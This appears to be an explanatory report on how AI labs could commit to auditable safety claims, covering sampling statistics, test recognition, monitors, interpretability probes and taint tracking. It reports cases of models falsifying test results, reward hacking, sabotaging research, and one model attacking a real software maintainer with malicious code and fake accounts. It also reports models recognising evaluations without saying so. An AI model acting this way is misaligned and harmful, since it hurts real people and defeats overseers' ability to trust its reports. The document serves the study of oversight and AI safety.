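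Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. Because Anthropic keeps the original wording in an archive, a reader can see that the goal also covered chemical weapons and ask for those results. An auditor could open a random sample of the internal and bounty findings and have experts rate them. The experts might still disagree about whether the internal findings met the criterion of being "more substantial in aggregate".

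Claims that a model lacks a capability are harder to commit to, because a single success disproves them and no number of failures can prove them. An auditor can randomly sample transcripts because the lab has a list of them, but nobody has a list of every way to prompt, retrain or equip a model, so the detection formula does not apply. OpenAI describes Critical cyber capability in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a lab that says its model falls short of this is making a claim about tools it may never have tried.

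Such a lab could instead commit to a narrower claim, for example that ten specialists spent 400 hours on the model with a stated set of tools and failed. An auditor can check that from the records. A second team, chosen after the commitment, could then spend another 400 hours on the same weights, using methods the lab did not know about in advance. If that team also failed, the evidence would be stronger, but it would still only be about two teams' efforts.

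A single sentence in a safety case may combine several kinds of claim. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that embedded assessors could test about monitors, the systems that watch a developer's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The first, that monitors cover every internal use of the models, is a procedure claim. An assessor could pick agents at random from the developer's job records and ask for their monitoring logs.

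The second claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment, in which a model runs inside the lab without authorisation. An assessor could turn this into a claim about measured behaviour by staging 100 rogue deployments and counting how many the monitors catch. The result would be only weak evidence about tricks that the assessor did not think of. The third claim is that the monitors are trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so this claim may depend on whether another model has hidden goals.

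### One claim from definition to verdict

Suppose the lab claims in its safety case that "the model falsifies test results in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks", where tests are small programs that check whether code works. Models sometimes falsify records. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used in AI monitoring.

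The lab first has to define falsification. It could say that the model falsifies a result if it reports that a test passed when the test failed or never ran, or if it changes a test or its recorded output without disclosing the change, in a way that makes a failure look like a pass. This definition leaves out intent, which a grader can't observe, so a careless false report also counts.

The definition also has to cover borderline cases. If the model skips a failing test and says that it did, it has not falsified anything. A harder case is code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer without doing the work, because the model's report that the test passes is then true. The lab can count this as falsification or make a separate claim about it, as long as it decides before seeing any results.

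The lab then commits to the model's weights, system prompt, tools and settings, along with the grader and the analysis plan. It also names the source of the tasks, such as recent requests from programmers who have agreed to share their work. A program can do most of the grading if each task runs in a sandbox that records every test and keeps the record where the model can't access it. The program then only has to compare that record with what the model reported. If the lab needs an AI model to interpret vague reports, it has to commit to that model and its instructions too.

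After the lab commits, the auditor uses a beacon value to draw 3,000 fresh tasks, and the model attempts each one once. If the auditor finds no falsifications, then by the rule of three the true falsification rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, which supports the lab's claim.

This test is strict enough to fail many models for which the claim is true. A model that falsifies results in 1 in 5,000 tasks has a 45 percent chance of doing so at least once in 3,000 tasks. The lab and the auditor could instead agree on about 10,500 tasks and allow up to five falsifications. A model at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would then have only about a 5 percent chance of passing, while the model with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would pass about 98 percent of the time. They have to agree on these numbers before the first task.

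The grader can also make mistakes. If it misses half of all falsifications, finding none in 3,000 tasks shows only that the true rate is below about 2 in 1,000. The auditor can estimate the grader's miss rate by mixing in 60 transcripts that contain known falsifications. If the grader catches all 60, its miss rate is probably below 5 percent, which hardly changes the result. The known falsifications have to be as subtle as real ones, or the test will underestimate the miss rate. The auditor can check for false alarms by rerunning the software tests in each transcript that the grader flags.

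Passing would be good evidence about this model with these tools on similar tasks. It would not cover week-long tasks if the sample contained only hour-long ones. The lab also has to show that the model would have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing it.

### When a model recognises the test

The best recent evidence on this comes from a July 2026 test in which AISI measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

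Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), released by AISI in October, examined whether that belief explained the attack. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

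After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

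A lab could therefore commit to a set of questions about right and wrong, let an auditor draw fresh ones, and pass without cheating even though its model attacks strangers. To test a claim about what a model does, the auditor has to give the model the task, not just ask about it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target, and tested eight models on them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

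| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognising such a test.

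There is another reason the zero for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as expecting the attack to be difficult, so it might attack if that were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A safety case that reported only the rates would make the two models look the same.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody would be harmed, its 32 percent attack rate may overstate what it would do in reality. But that belief is a poor reason to discount an attack, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while believing the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model says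 it is in a simulation.

In the coding example, test recognition could make the lab's result almost worthless. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tasks as tests and never falsifies anything in those. Only the remaining 3,000 × (1 − r) tasks provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound becomes

3 / (3,000 × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90 percent of the tasks, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, even if the lab committed carefully to everything else.

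An auditor can't simply correct for this, because r is hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2 percent of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have identified the test during the run without writing that down. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

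Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes an experiment in which Lindsey's team subtracted a signal associated with this recognition from the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0 to 8 percent. An auditor could run the 3,000 coding tasks with and without such a change and report both results. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the lower figure, although the change may affect the model's behaviour in other ways. A small difference might only mean that the auditor had suppressed the wrong signal.

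### Checking work the model has already done

An auditor can avoid the problem in routine work by checking real tasks instead of setting a test. Every hour, the lab commits to its logs of real coding tasks, and a later beacon value selects 3,000 of those tasks. The auditor reruns the software tests in each one and compares the results with what the model told the user. The model did the work before the selection was made, so nothing distinguished the audited tasks from the others. Some models state that they are in a simulation even during real use, but this doesn't invalidate the sample, because it records how they behaved with real users.

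The logs contain users' code, so the lab would need the users' permission or a secure place for the auditor to work. The sample is also limited to situations that have already come up. A model that reports its test results honestly every day might still sabotage a project if it had an unusual opportunity, and a random sample of ordinary work is unlikely to include such an opportunity.

Auditors have to stage rare situations like this, and the model may then recognise the test. When UK AISI tested whether models would carry on with an attempt to sabotage research, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 never. UK AISI urges caution about these results because models increasingly recognise evaluations and its tests cover only some kinds of misaligned behaviour. A lab could commit to the 0 percent for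 Opus 4.7 as a measured result, but it would need to know why the model stopped before claiming that Opus 4.7 would never sabotage research.

### Could a lab commit to what it finds inside the model?

If behaviour is ambiguous, the lab could try to commit to measurements of the model's internals. At each layer, a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that checks them for a particular pattern. Before anyone draws the inputs, the lab could commit to the weights, and the auditor to a probe and a threshold. Anyone with access to the model could then rerun the measurement and get the same result.

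As with test questions, the lab needs to commit to a model before it learns which probe the auditor will use. Otherwise, it could train the model until the probe's reading fell, which might change how the model represents its goal without removing the goal.

This procedure would make the reading reliable, but not its interpretation. For some probes, an auditor can check the interpretation against what the model did. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score instead of doing its task. An auditor could collect fresh runs, use the files to determine whether the model cheated in each one, and count how often the probe was wrong. The lab could then commit to a claim such as "the probe catches at least 95 percent of cheating on tasks like these".

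Nobody can collect a similar set of models with and without hidden goals, because nobody knows for certain which ordinary models have them. Researchers can instead train a model to be misaligned on purpose and see whether their tools reveal it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) did this with a tool that translates activations into text. AI agents that used it investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents with other tools. This shows that the tool can help find a planted goal, but a goal that arose by accident during training might look quite different.

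The tool consists of two models, one that describes a set of activations in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers used independent methods to support these findings. The findings needed that support because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful to what the audited model is computing, so a description could be wrong even if an auditor reproduced it word for word.

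According to Lindsey (3 December 2026), Anthropic now bases some production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey reports that the team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult, to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

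A lab cannot rest a claim of "no hidden goals" on a measurement that its own developers would not rely on as their main defence, even if the commitment is flawless. The lab can still commit to the measurement as supporting evidence. A dated series of readings from every model version would show whether a warning sign had appeared before a release, and the lab could not later deny having seen it. If the tools improve, researchers could also remeasure the committed weights.

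In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that a safeguard can never be completely sound if it depends on translating a model's activations into words, however much the translation improves. The model computes with activations, not language, so any translation may lose something. This is a good reason not to treat a clean reading as proof, but an auditor can still learn a lot from a probe that is wrong 5 percent of the time, provided that the error rate has been measured.

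Mickens recommends safeguards that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. One is taint tracking, in which a computer labels all the data a model produces and follows it wherever it goes. The lab can then forbid the model's output from influencing certain files, such as the program that grades the model's work.

In its safety case, the lab can't show that the coding assistant has no goal of tampering with the grader, but it may be able to show that nothing the assistant wrote ever reached the grader. The lab could commit to a rule against such transfers and to hourly logs of where the data went, and an auditor could check hours chosen at random. The claim covers only one way the model could do harm, and only the computers that keep such logs, but an auditor could find out if it was false.
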